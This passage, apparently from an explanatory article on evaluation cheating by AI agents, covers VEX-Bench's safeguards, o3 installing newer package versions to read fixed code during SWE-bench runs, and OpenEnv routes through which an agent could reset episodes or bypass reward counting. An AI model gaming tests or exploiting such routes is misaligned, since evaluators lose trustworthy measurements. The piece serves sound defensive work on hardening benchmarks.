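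VEX-Bench combines several of these remedies. Its agents work in isolated containers without the labels or scoring files. Shi and colleagues also removed the git history and supplied only a snapshot of the project at the relevant commit. The agents submit a written judgement, so there are no test programs for them to change.

The agents keep their web access, because looking up a vulnerability is part of a security analyst's job. Shi and colleagues relied on the answers not being online, since security experts had labelled the cases by hand. They checked this in two ways:

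- They read the public discussions of the software changes behind all 75 cases. Three discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable, but none contained the experts' labels.
- They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to complete the text of 19 of these changes from memory, without tools. Only one of the 38 attempts matched the original, and the matching words were also in the title that the model had received.

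These checks are reassuring about the original experiment, but they may not protect later ones. The public release is meant to include the labels, which an agent with web access could then find. Shi and colleagues also did not compare results with and without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much cheating the safeguards prevented.

Removing the history is not enough if the answers are online. In CAISI's SWE-bench runs, o3 also used a package manager to install a newer version of the software and read the corrected code.

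### OpenEnv's separate routes

The OpenEnv framework is designed to prevent some of these problems. According to Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments*, the training software controls an episode through `reset()`, `step()` and `state()`, normally over a connection called `/ws`. The agent acts through tools, which are available at `/mcp`. OpenEnv raises an error if a developer names a tool `reset`, `step`, `state` or `close`.

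The server has two modes, which Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode* describes:

| Route | Simulation mode | Production mode |
|---|---|---|
| `/mcp` | Yes | Yes |
| `/ws` | Yes | Yes |
| `/reset`, `/step`, `/state` | Yes | No |

Simulation mode is the default, so a developer who doesn't choose a mode gets all the control routes. That default suits training, where the trainer needs those routes, but it is risky if the agent can send its own requests to the server.

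Production mode does not remove the risk, because `/ws` also accepts requests to reset the episode or return its state. Hugging Face warns that this route is for infrastructure and should not be exposed to agents, so operators have to block it with network rules or a login. But Hugging Face also lists `/ws` among the "safe endpoints" of production mode in its reference documentation, and a developer who reads only that page could easily leave the route open.

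The agent's own route, `/mcp`, can also be a problem during training. In simulation mode, tool calls are supposed to go through `step()`, which counts them and computes the reward. A direct call to `/mcp` bypasses the reward, the step count and the end of the episode, so an agent with network access could gather information without using steps. There are no reports of agents doing this.

The reserved names stop a tool from being called `state`, but a tool called `get_details` can still return the same information. Separate routes also leave the inherited `reward`, `done` and `metadata` fields in the observation, so the developer still needs a filter. Most OpenEnv environments still use their own action formats rather than the tool-based design.

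### What the fixes cost

Hardening can make a task less realistic. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, but also to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. CAISI therefore now keeps coding agents fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

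Written rules have the same trade-off. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench prohibited looking up further details of the vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new prompt allows downloading the source code but forbids looking up published analyses and attacks. It also gave transcript reviewers a clearer standard, which reduced false alarms.

Removing fields can take away context that agents need. Without units, error messages or earlier commits, an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. A reasonable test for keeping a field is whether the agent will have the same information in actual use. Removing fields need not hurt performance much. In Thaman's tests, the combined changes that cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% barely affected the success rate.

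Changing the format can also break other software. A trained policy with 40 inputs cannot run on 39. When Gym's `step()` went from four return values to five, programs written for four stopped working. Developers can avoid much of this by filtering out the field in the harness and leaving the server's reply and the logs unchanged. For a trained policy, they can keep the field's slot and fill it with a constant, although a policy that relied on the field will still need retraining.

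After the change, developers need to give the environment a new version number and rerun the old models. Shao and colleagues also recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring change. A new model may find a field that an earlier one missed, and a framework update can bring back a field that the developers had removed.
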